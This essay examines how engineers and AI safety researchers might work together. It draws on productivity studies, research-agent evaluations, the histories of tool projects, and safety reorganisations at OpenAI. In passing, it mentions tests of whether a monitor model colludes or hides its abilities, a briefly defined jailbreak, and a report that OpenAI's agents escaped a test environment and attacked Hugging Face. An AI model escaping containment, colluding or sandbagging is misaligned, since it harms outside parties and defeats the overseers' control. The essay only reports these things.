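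People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

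The programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. It also came from programmers who knew their own code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings. It matters more here that the programmers were wrong about whether the tool had helped, even though they could look at a clock and at finished code. A theorist judging whether a conversation improved a half-formed idea has much less evidence to use.

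METR tried to update the result with a new experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task times by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had returned from the first study, and by 4 per cent for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals range from a reduction in task time to a 9 per cent increase. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

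In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst who writes as TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving. If that holds up, people may have some sense of where a tool helps most, even when they misjudge how much. A researcher's opinion could then be a reasonable way to choose what the engineer works on next, but a poor way to decide whether the project is succeeding.

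Self-reports have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were that AI had raised it by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of days, but gain little because the project didn't need it.

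METR doubts the larger claims. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

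A pair could copy METR's trial by flipping a coin to decide which of the researcher's tasks may use the tool. The result would be less flattering to the tool than a questionnaire, but imprecise. With 246 tasks, METR's interval extended about 18 percentage points on either side of its estimate. If the tasks vary as much, a researcher with 40 tasks should expect something like 45 points on either side, so the pair could detect an effect only if the tool roughly halved the time. Theoretical work may not produce 40 comparable tasks in a year. A colleague who checks the researcher's arguments for errors, without knowing which ones the tool helped with, would probably teach the pair more than timing the tasks would.

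### When experts judge whole projects

A tool can pass all its small tests and still be bad at research. Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure research ability directly with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

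They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how the personas that LLMs adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that have shifted. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments.

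The reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa reviewed the one on personas, which scored 2 out of 6. He found the experiments "bizarre" and the writing so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen reviewed the one on tabular data, which scored 1 out of 6. He objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They needed people only for logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran them, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing.

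The agents' response to criticism is the finding most relevant to pairing. AI reviewers assessed their work, and the reviewer built into the agents' own set-up never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of questioning the approach. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but settled on one after five hours. The researcher therefore has to identify which fault is fatal to the project as well as list the faults, and a box for highlighting sentences doesn't provide for that.

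The experiment tested only agents working alone, so it doesn't show whether a researcher reading along would have rescued these projects. Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and might have preferred their own solutions. The team discloses as a possible bias that some members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found real shifted data where the first had relied mainly on artificial shifts. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

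These results are compatible with the success of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which had a benchmark score to improve. The agents in these results had no such score, so they had to judge for themselves when they had answered the question, and they did this badly.

Bad writing makes the reviewer's job even harder. *Inarticulacy by default* (2026), a forum post from the autumn, predicts that safety staff at AI companies will receive more and more research they can't follow, and will accept it as long as their performance figures rise. Some commenters were more hopeful. One called the problem a product fault that companies will fix like any other, and another said that models had become much better over the past year at explaining proofs on settled topics. A third had found that Claude Opus 5.5 explained simple subjects better than earlier models but still struggled with complex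 systems. None of these commenters had measured how well models explain their work. A pair can do this with little effort if the researcher restates the tool's argument from memory and they check the restatement against the original.

### Theory and experiment

How much a tool can help depends heavily on the kind of safety research. Dan Braun was working on parameter decomposition, an attempt to understand neural networks by splitting their parameters into simpler parts. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, Braun (2025) estimated in June 2025 that another 6 to 12 months of work on tools, with no better models, could make this research 3 to 5 times faster than a year earlier. His team spent most of its time trying many training settings on very small models, studying the results, and trying again. He imagined many agents each doing a few rounds of this while people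 reviewed the most promising results. He expected people to keep designing the better training methods, though a list of AI suggestions might give them an idea.

Two months later he cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team was still on the same research programme but had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the measurements were harder to interpret, so more of the work was thinking about which variant made sense. Both figures are one person's forecasts, and METR's results give reason to suspect they are too high. The drop is still informative because it happened within one project. An engineer who builds a tool for a researcher's current bottleneck may find that the bottleneck has changed by the time the tool is ready.

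A commenter agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial work, but doubted that this work was easy to automate. Given spare time, they would improve their own infrastructure and search methods before handing anything to agents. Those improvements are still a job for an engineer, though they have little to do with LLMs.

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, theorists similarly reported that Claude Code could quickly write simple experiments that mostly tested what they had asked for, but they found its taste mediocre and wouldn't let it work unsupervised on their research code. One commenter considered Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol definite improvements at what earlier models already did fairly well, but was still testing both. Another had seen no significant difference on new theory, but had become lazy about testing.

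For a theorist, searching for known results is probably the best task to start the feedback loop with. The theorist can open the cited paper and check whether it contains the theorem and whether the theorem applies, and the engineer can store the correction in the database the same day. Judging a new definition may take the theorist months, and by then the engineer may be working with a different model.

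## How does the design change from one pair to two organisations?

A pair can change the tool within an afternoon of getting a bad answer, because the engineer has only one researcher to consult. With more people, the same engineering can help more researchers, but corrections take longer to reach someone who can act on them, and the tool has to suit people who want different things. The table compares the three sizes that Demski proposed. No published trial seems to have compared them directly, so the entries are judgements based on the cases below.

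| | One pair | Two teams in one organisation | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Hours to days | Days if the people concerned work together, weeks if reports go through managers | Weeks to months, and often only a form or usage records |
| Fit to one researcher | Close | A compromise among colleagues with related work | Loose, because the tool suits a typical user |
| Researchers served | One, perhaps a few more | Everyone in the organisation, if they take it up | Possibly hundreds or thousands, if they take it up |
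| Cost | One salary and computing, all for one person's research | Several salaries and some management, shared between projects | A whole organisation, including fundraising and finding users |
| When someone leaves | The arrangement ends | Colleagues can cover some of the work, but not every speciality | The tool can survive the loss of an engineer, but perhaps not of a founder |

### When a pair's code spreads

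Other people can come to depend on a pair's tools. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, published in early 2025, describes how John Hughes and Ethan Perez run experiments on LLMs, and includes code that they reuse. Hughes is an independent alignment researcher, and Perez mentors new safety researchers alongside colleagues from Anthropic. Both do research, so they aren't the researcher and engineer that Demski had in mind, but they work closely together and explain how the engineering changes once others rely on it.

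They distinguish between two ways of working. In de-risk mode, they want to know quickly whether an idea works at all, so they write rough code in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and skip most documentation and review. Perez does about three quarters of his work this way. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests, in about 50 lines of code. In extended project mode, several people rely on the same code, and one bug can force them to repeat days or weeks of experiments, so they add tests, code review and a more careful structure.

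A pair that builds a tool for one theorist can go a long time without documenting it or testing it thoroughly, because the engineer knows which parts are broken. Once ten researchers use the tool, the engineer has to document it, test it and answer questions, which leaves less time for the original theorist.

Hughes and Perez made two shared code repositories for a group of researchers in the MATS programme. They thought new researchers were duplicating a lot of work because experimental alignment research had few standard templates. One repository, safety-tooling, holds code for common jobs such as sending many requests to a model at once, fine-tuning, and filling in prompt templates. Researchers copy the other, safety-examples, as a starting point for new projects. They can include the shared tools without following strict engineering practices in the rest of their code.

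They give no figure for the time saved, and some responses suggest the tools suit certain researchers better than others. One mentor passed the advice to people who study the inner workings of models, but noted that not all of it applied because their experiments often take minutes or even seconds. Another commenter advised researchers to minimise their use of libraries they don't understand, and to write their own few lines of code for storing model responses.

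Safety-tooling also had a larger competitor in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing LLMs, which already did much of the same work and a good deal more. Hughes and Perez acknowledged this and planned to concentrate on tools that Inspect lacked. Any pair that builds general infrastructure is likely to face a larger competitor too. A tool that checks one theorist's definitions has no such competitor, but only that theorist uses it.

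### Two teams in one organisation

A joint organisation could serve several researchers without giving up daily contact. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from studies of ordinary companies that combine AI specialists with people who know a product or its users. These studies are only analogies, because a company can often tell within months whether people use its product, while a safety team may not know for years whether its research was worth doing.

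*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) studies a Norwegian banking and insurance company with roughly 2,300 employees. It draws on 18 interviews with 15 people, held between October 2025 and March 2026, and ten days of observation of each of two teams. The company's data scientists had traditionally worked outside the software teams, and staff called them "internal consultants". In the new arrangement, two of them were full members of a seven-person team building an AI system to read documents in insurance cases. The team also included developers, a designer, a prompt engineer and a product manager.

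Members valued the change mainly because they spent less time waiting. One said that waiting for another team to fix something was the biggest obstacle in a large organisation. Working together also showed that developers and data scientists had different ideas of when a job was finished. Developers considered it done once data moved through the system, but data scientists began their real assessment at that point. A safety researcher and an engineer could easily disagree in the same way about a tool that runs without errors but gives shallow answers.

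Delays remained, however. The builders depended on a second team of about ten people, who knew the insurance work and would eventually own the system. The builders worked on the project full-time, but it wasn't in the second team's plans, and one of that team's members said they might spend 10 per cent of their time on AI if they were lucky. The product managers intended to meet every week but met about every other week. The builders waited for the second team to approve changes to its code. An AI component once disrupted an application that advisers used every day, and the developers on the two teams hadn't discussed it directly. The second team later moved to the floor below, but one member said this made no difference.

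In a safety organisation, the researchers would be in the second team's position. Demski's condition is that they keep their own research programme, so testing a tool always competes with their main work. Stray and colleagues recommend that the teams agree on priorities, that the receiving team reserve time, and that the individuals who depend on each other sit together. Their study ended before the handover, so it doesn't show whether following this advice gets a system adopted. They interviewed people on both teams, but gained access through someone on the building team.

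Counting the possible links between pairs of people helps explain why the boundary causes so much trouble. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such links, so five researchers and five engineers in one team have 45, of which 25 connect a researcher with an engineer. If they instead form two teams of five, and each team talks to the other only through one liaison, each team has 10 internal links and one link connects the teams, for a total of 21.

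Maintaining 21 links takes much less time than 45, but almost all the saving comes from cutting the contact between researchers and engineers that pairing is meant to provide. A researcher who finds a fault now tells the researchers' liaison, who tells the engineers' liaison, who tells the engineer responsible. If the liaisons meet once a fortnight, a report takes a week on average to reach the engineers.

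The single link is also fragile. If a liaison leaves, the two teams lose contact until someone else takes over, whereas a team of ten that loses one member still has 36 links among the remaining nine. Even a well-connected team can lose a skill that nobody else has. Members of the Norwegian building team couldn't easily do one another's jobs, although Stray and colleagues think they partly made up for this by knowing who knew what. But knowing who can fine-tune the model no longer helps if the only engineer who can do it resigns.

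A liaison also has to judge what is worth passing on. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations about building AI products. Designers and engineers often finished their own specifications before they understood each other's constraints. One AI team devised a detailed scheme for labelling media, then asked a designer where the labels could go on the screen. The labels meant little to users and needed extensive rework. At another company, an engineer dismissed a designer's detailed specification as "garbage" because it didn't reflect how anyone would build the system.

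Inviting people earlier didn't fully solve the problem. One engineer said that designers complained about joining late but were busy when asked to join early. In the more successful teams, people delayed settling the design and showed one another details that a tidy specification would have hidden, which Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions". In a safety organisation, an engineer might show a researcher the exact prompt and the passages the search found, and the researcher might share an unfinished argument with its doubtful step marked. They can do this across a team boundary without everyone attending every meeting.

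A larger organisation also has to decide whether to have a central engineering team. Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization*, discussed this with staff at an embedded software company of about 20,000 people. Some participants feared that a central AI team would become a "super team" that learned a great deal while the rest of the company fell behind and queued for its help. They also expected that separate teams left to themselves would duplicate work and build incompatible agents. Overall, they preferred common standards, with an "AI ambassador" in each team to do the building. One warned that part-time arrangements are very hard to manage when a project has urgent work.

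These expectations come from people at one company after a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, and the paper gives the number of participants as 40 in one place and 100 in another. Still, the ambassador model looks promising for a safety organisation with several research groups. Each engineer could spend most of the week with one group and a fixed day with the other engineers. This would keep much of a pair's closeness without each group building its own version of the same basic software. But the organisation would need an engineer for each group and a manager who stops urgent work from taking over the shared day.

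### Reach depends on adoption

The case for a separate organisation depends on how many people use its tools. In an illustrative example, one engineer raises one researcher's output by 50 per cent, which is worth half an additional researcher. Five engineers in a separate organisation build a tool that raises each user's output by only 5 per cent. If 100 researchers use it, the gain is worth five additional researchers, or one per engineer.

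| Arrangement | Engineers | Researchers using the tool | Researchers' worth of output added | Added per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Organisation, all 100 adopt | 5 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Organisation, 50 adopt | 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Organisation, 30 adopt | 5 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

With full adoption, the organisation gets twice as much from each engineer as the pair does. The two are equal at 50 users, and with 30 the organisation gets less. An organisation that can't expect half its potential users to adopt the tool should consider carefully whether it could help a few of them much more.

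These figures leave out the researchers' own time. Suppose the paired researcher spends one day in five working with the engineer. If they produce 1.5 times as much in the remaining 80 per cent, the net gain is only 20 per cent, or 0.2 researchers. If each user of the shared tool spends 1 per cent of their time learning it and reporting faults, the 30 users together gain about 1.2 researchers' worth of output, or 0.24 per engineer. The organisation then gains slightly more per engineer than the pair, even with poor adoption. So the comparison depends heavily on how much of the researcher's week pairing takes, which is easy to record.

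The calculation also gives every researcher's output equal value. Someone who shares Wentworth's view that very few people are working on the hard problems might prefer a large gain for one of those few to a small gain for 100 others. However, a separate organisation also employs people who build nothing, such as fundraisers, so its gain per salary is lower than its gain per engineer.

### Ought and Elicit

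Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, built Elicit, the most widely used of the tools considered here. Elicit is a research assistant that uses language models to find relevant papers and extract information from them. As its approach to safety, Ought argued that developers should supervise how an AI system reaches an answer, and not just judge the answer. It saw Elicit partly as a way to show that systems supervised this way could be useful.

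Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000, and Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) lists a further $358,000. When asked how Elicit would become financially sustainable, Ought said it was experimenting with donations from individual researchers and might launch more commercial products, such as a service for organisations to run Elicit on their own documents.

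Ought's work also illustrates a broader argument that AI safety needs product builders, including designers, product managers and infrastructure engineers. On this view, the field now has concrete ideas for safer systems, and researchers need partners who can turn them into something people use. One of Ought's tools recorded the steps in a long chain of AI reasoning, and a designer had to find a way to show the chain's overall structure while still letting the user examine a single step. Infrastructure engineers could record every exchange with a model so that Ought could later train a cheaper model to do the same task.

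Product managers had a harder choice. If Ought spent too much effort on features that pleased users, it would learn little about supervising AI reasoning. If it concentrated on the research, it might show only that its ideas were interesting in theory. One engineer in a pair is unlikely to be good at all these jobs, which is a reason for a larger organisation. But the argument came from within Ought, which employed such people, and it rests on examples of useful work rather than a comparison of products made with and without them.

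In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose, and that most of Ought's staff had moved there (Ought, 2023). Three board members with no conflict of interest decided on the sale, with legal advice and an independent valuation. Ought kept a share in the new company. Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it every month, including some at Harvard, MIT, Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI.

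That is many times the number of people who work on AI safety, so most users must have been doing something else. A company with these customers has good reason to build what a pharmaceutical researcher needs, but little reason to help a theorist choose between two definitions of trust. The board saw this range of uses as part of the mission. It wanted progress in machine learning to help people answer difficult questions, and thought it might be important to keep people's ability to do so as advanced as the technology allowed.

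Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit in the spin-off, leaving very few at the original nonprofit. Ought expected its operations to be minimal for several years, and said it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, lists revenue of $2.16 million and expenses of $2.41 million for 2024, but these totals don't show what the money paid for. Elicit says it shares Ought's mission, and some of the safety work may have moved there with the staff. But moving nearly everyone to the tool company doesn't meet Demski's condition.

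### A chatbot built by volunteers

The AI Safety Chatbot, also known as Stampy, stayed within the field but had far less money. It belongs to AISafety.info, a website Rob Miles started, with hundreds of human-written answers to questions about the dangers of AI. The chatbot was meant to answer the many questions the writers hadn't covered. It grew out of AlignmentSearch, an entry for a $5,000 prize that ArthurB offered in *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* for a chatbot that could discuss alignment.

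AISafety.info's launch announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, described a tool for newcomers and for researchers and engineers who wanted to learn about a specific topic. The chatbot cited the passages it retrieved and offered answers at three levels of complexity. Users could report an invented claim or a poor source through an online form, and the team planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to compare prompts. Demski considered such buttons far too limited, but a volunteer team that rarely meets its users has few better ways to collect feedback.

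*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* reviews screen recordings of some of those users from early June to the beginning of August 2024, by which time the chatbot was running on Claude. Most of the early use came from developers testing it. Many visits were very short. Some visitors chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another. A few typed serious questions of their own, including a game programmer in Cape Town who was thinking of moving into AI safety, and the reviewer found the answers satisfactory. Most of the strange replies came from a single bug, and the reviewer had worked out how to fix it.

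The review includes no examples of anyone using the chatbot for safety research, although a visitor's job isn't always clear from a recording. On this evidence, the chatbot was a modestly useful introduction for outsiders. Watching the recordings was still a good way to test it. For example, the reviewer noticed that a visitor who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" got a generated answer even though a person had already written one. A form would probably have missed this, because the visitor had no way to know that a better answer existed.

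AISafety.info had little money for programming. Its 2023 appeal, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, reported grants of about $46,000 and $54,000, both for people to write and edit answers. The team had also applied for money to pay developers, but had not yet received any. Volunteers working in their free time built the site, which had 15,000 visitors in the 30 days before the appeal. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, future plans depended on funding and on how much time the volunteers could give. A donation page for AISafety.info mentions possibly hiring developers and a chief executive if larger donations come in.

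Someone later asked under the launch announcement whether other projects had superseded the chatbot, and no one replied there. General-purpose chatbots can now search the web and cite papers, so a small team's chatbot would have to offer something more specialised to be worth maintaining.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research was closer to the separate engineering organisation that Demski had imagined. Before co-founding it, Jacques Thibodeau spent part of 2024 building an Alignment Research Assistant that would work inside a code editor. He looked for safety researchers to try early versions, and wanted to know within two or three months whether it was useful enough to become a serious project. He then teamed up with Ronak Mehta in an incubator for AI safety organisations. Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and had worked on mathematically guaranteed safety at MATS. Both had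 experience of research and engineering.

In 2025 Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, shared their appeal for funding. They were developing two products. Seed would help a researcher turn an idea into a detailed plan and some initial code. The other would take a plan, read the relevant literature, write the software, evaluate the results and produce a report. It cost them roughly $100 per reasonably sized research question, excluding specialised chips, and they had collected more than 400 open questions in AI safety to run through it.

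Coordinal's founders planned to work directly with a small group of researchers and show them clear benefits before expanding. They would publish the research but keep the system private, giving access only to vetted alignment researchers, out of concern that it could also speed up capabilities work. This restriction also kept the market small. Elicit could spread its costs over scientists in every field, while Coordinal would have had to recover its costs from a few hundred or few thousand people, many of whom depend on grants themselves.

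Raising money took up much of the first half of 2025. The public appeal brought in an initial $10,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with risks from AI, rejected an application because it couldn't fund for-profit organisations. The founders had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit, but that was too late for that round. At one point they had enough nonprofit funding for six months. They also raised $125,000 from an investor, registered a company and gave workshops for MATS researchers.

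The founders separated in October 2025. Mehta found a new partner in November, but they parted in late January 2026. He then wound the startup down in the first quarter, after a last attempt to release an app for researchers and get a leading score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do research engineering. An organisation this small can lose half its leadership when one person leaves, just as a pair can, but it also has to find investors, incorporate and attract users.

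Coordinal's closure is weak evidence about whether safety researchers wanted its tools. General coding agents were improving quickly over the same period, and Coordinal had very little money to keep up with them. Its founders were also working on two products for different users at the same time, one to help people use AI and one to automate whole projects.

The Alignment Research Dataset, an earlier piece of this work that Jacques Thibodeau helped build in about 2022, has outlasted the organisations around it. AISafety.info later cleaned it up, set it up to collect new articles, and offered it to anyone. Thibodeau says that someone on OpenAI's alignment team has used it and that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has used it for evaluations. A dataset is much easier to hand over than a tool built around one theorist's way of thinking, because an engineer can connect it to any current model without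 having met the people who made it.

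## What changes when the work sits inside an AI company?

Coordinal Research and the volunteers at AISafety.info were short of money and could use only models that AI companies had already released. At a company that trains its own models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, an engineer can work with a model before the public does and ask the people who trained it why it behaves as it does. The company also has far more computing power than a charity could buy. And if a researcher finds a better way to train a model to be honest, colleagues can apply it to a product that millions of people use. But the company decides what the pair works on, how much computing power it gets, what it may publish and how long the pairing lasts.

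### Early access and its price

Early access is most useful for work that has to be ready when a new model arrives. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) recommends that developers prepare pipelines into which they can plug each new model. One example is a trusted monitor, a model that checks what another model does and that developers have enough reason to trust in that role. Before the new model is finished, researchers write tests for whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to check and whether it hides its abilities when tested. When the model arrives, they run the tests, and if it passes, they can use it as a monitor at once. Someone outside the company can write the same tests, but can't run them until the company grants access.

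Hobbhahn calls this pipeline automation, because the AI carries out a procedure that people designed. In 2025 he thought models were ready for a good deal of it, but was much more sceptical about research automation, in which the AI also supplies the ideas. Pipelines suit a company's engineers well, since they know when the next model is due and can fine-tune it themselves.

Safety researchers at a company with a lot of computing power may not get to use it. Hobbhahn notes that a shortage of computing power may hold up a safety method that requires training at scale, and that its supporters then need political backing inside the company just when other teams want the same machines. He thinks winning that backing takes a lot of preparation.

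Frequent releases also take up researchers' time. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models much more often and that release cycles had become much shorter. If a safety team spends three weeks checking each new model, the checks take up 12 per cent of its time when the company releases a model every 26 weeks. With a release every eight weeks, they take up 38 per cent, leaving much less time for research or for testing an engineer's tools.

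A manager can also more easily justify a tool that finds faults in the next release than one that helps a theorist, even if the theorist works in the same building.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and to do so within four years. It planned to start by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, the goal Demski later criticised. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that July, for use over the four years.

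OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate from Safety Systems, which worked on preventing misuse of existing models and products, according to Kommersant's Russian news report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. In principle, this let Superalignment's researchers continue their work when a product was due.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was less generous than it may sound, because it was based on what the company had secured by July 2023. If a company has 100 units of computing power and sets aside 20, then grows to 1,000 units, those 20 units are only 2 per cent of the total. The team doesn't seem to have received even this amount. People familiar with its requests told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never come close to getting the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned it down when it asked for more.

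Leike resigned that month, shortly after Sutskever left, and Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike then wrote that OpenAI had put eye-catching products ahead of safety culture and processes, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time.

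OpenAI gave a milder account, saying it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Both accounts could be accurate. Researchers who moved to other groups could keep working on alignment, and some may have ended up closer to the engineers they needed. But teams that compete for computing power need leaders with enough influence to argue for it, and Superalignment had just lost two such leaders.

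More people left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought those who left had given up without coordinating. This is a former employee's estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team.

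Some of the research continued at a competitor. Superalignment had studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more intelligent than they are. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024, and two years later Anthropic had its own AI agents working on the same problem. Researchers can take ideas to a new employer fairly easily, but engineers have to leave behind any tools they built on a company's private code and unreleased models.

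### Reorganisations since 2024

OpenAI has rearranged its safety work several times since then. Miles Brundage, who led a team on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the work would pass to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage didn't say how OpenAI was redeploying the other staff. Brundage had also run into problems over research he wanted to publish. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

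In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as apparently the successor to Superalignment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. That month Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving too. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation around his departure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

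A pair might benefit from this merger. If the same person manages the safety researchers and the training engineers, a researcher who needs an engineer for a month has only one manager to convince. But that manager also has to choose between the safety work and the next model, and Chen's memo presented the change as a response to faster training and releases. When safety has its own senior leader, two people at least have to argue out a disagreement about priorities.

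Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

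Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They disagree partly about whether people in separate teams with a common manager still count as a team. An engineer building a tool for testing dangerous capabilities might now have to satisfy three groups with different priorities.

Several other senior people left that summer, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), they included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and the head of ethics. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation.

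OpenAI's changes to reporting lines came often enough to threaten slow projects. A tool that takes two years to become useful needs support from whoever is in charge throughout, and a new manager may not see why the previous one funded it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI did less safety research after each change, since reporting lines are a poor guide to how much work gets done.

### Contact with outside researchers

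A company can also restrict what its staff tell outsiders, which led to a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. The company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

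OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

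The three fired researchers published a joint letter on 8 October, saying they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outside organisations, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had not mentioned a further breach of trust, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company had not published its specific reasons for the dismissals by 9 October, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

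Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make it harder for its engineers to work with researchers elsewhere. An engineer who isn't sure what company policy allows will probably send a summary instead of a full record of what the model did, and the summary may leave out a fault the researcher would have noticed.

David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, left that autumn and explained why in *The Atlantic*, criticising the company's culture and its approach to developing AI. Kommersant calls him the head of the safety department, but in August OpenAI had described Jain as head of safety, so Robinson's role was probably narrower.

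OpenAI has continued to announce safety tools. *Safety*, the company's list of its safety news, includes a November 2026 post introducing Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI had an obvious use for it after its agents escaped from a test environment that summer. A company can be expected to pay for this kind of safety engineering, whether or not it also helps independent research.

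### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic distinguishes less between the two jobs. It has told applicants for technical posts that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. A safety researcher there may therefore already have the engineer they need on the same project, without anyone setting up a formal pair.

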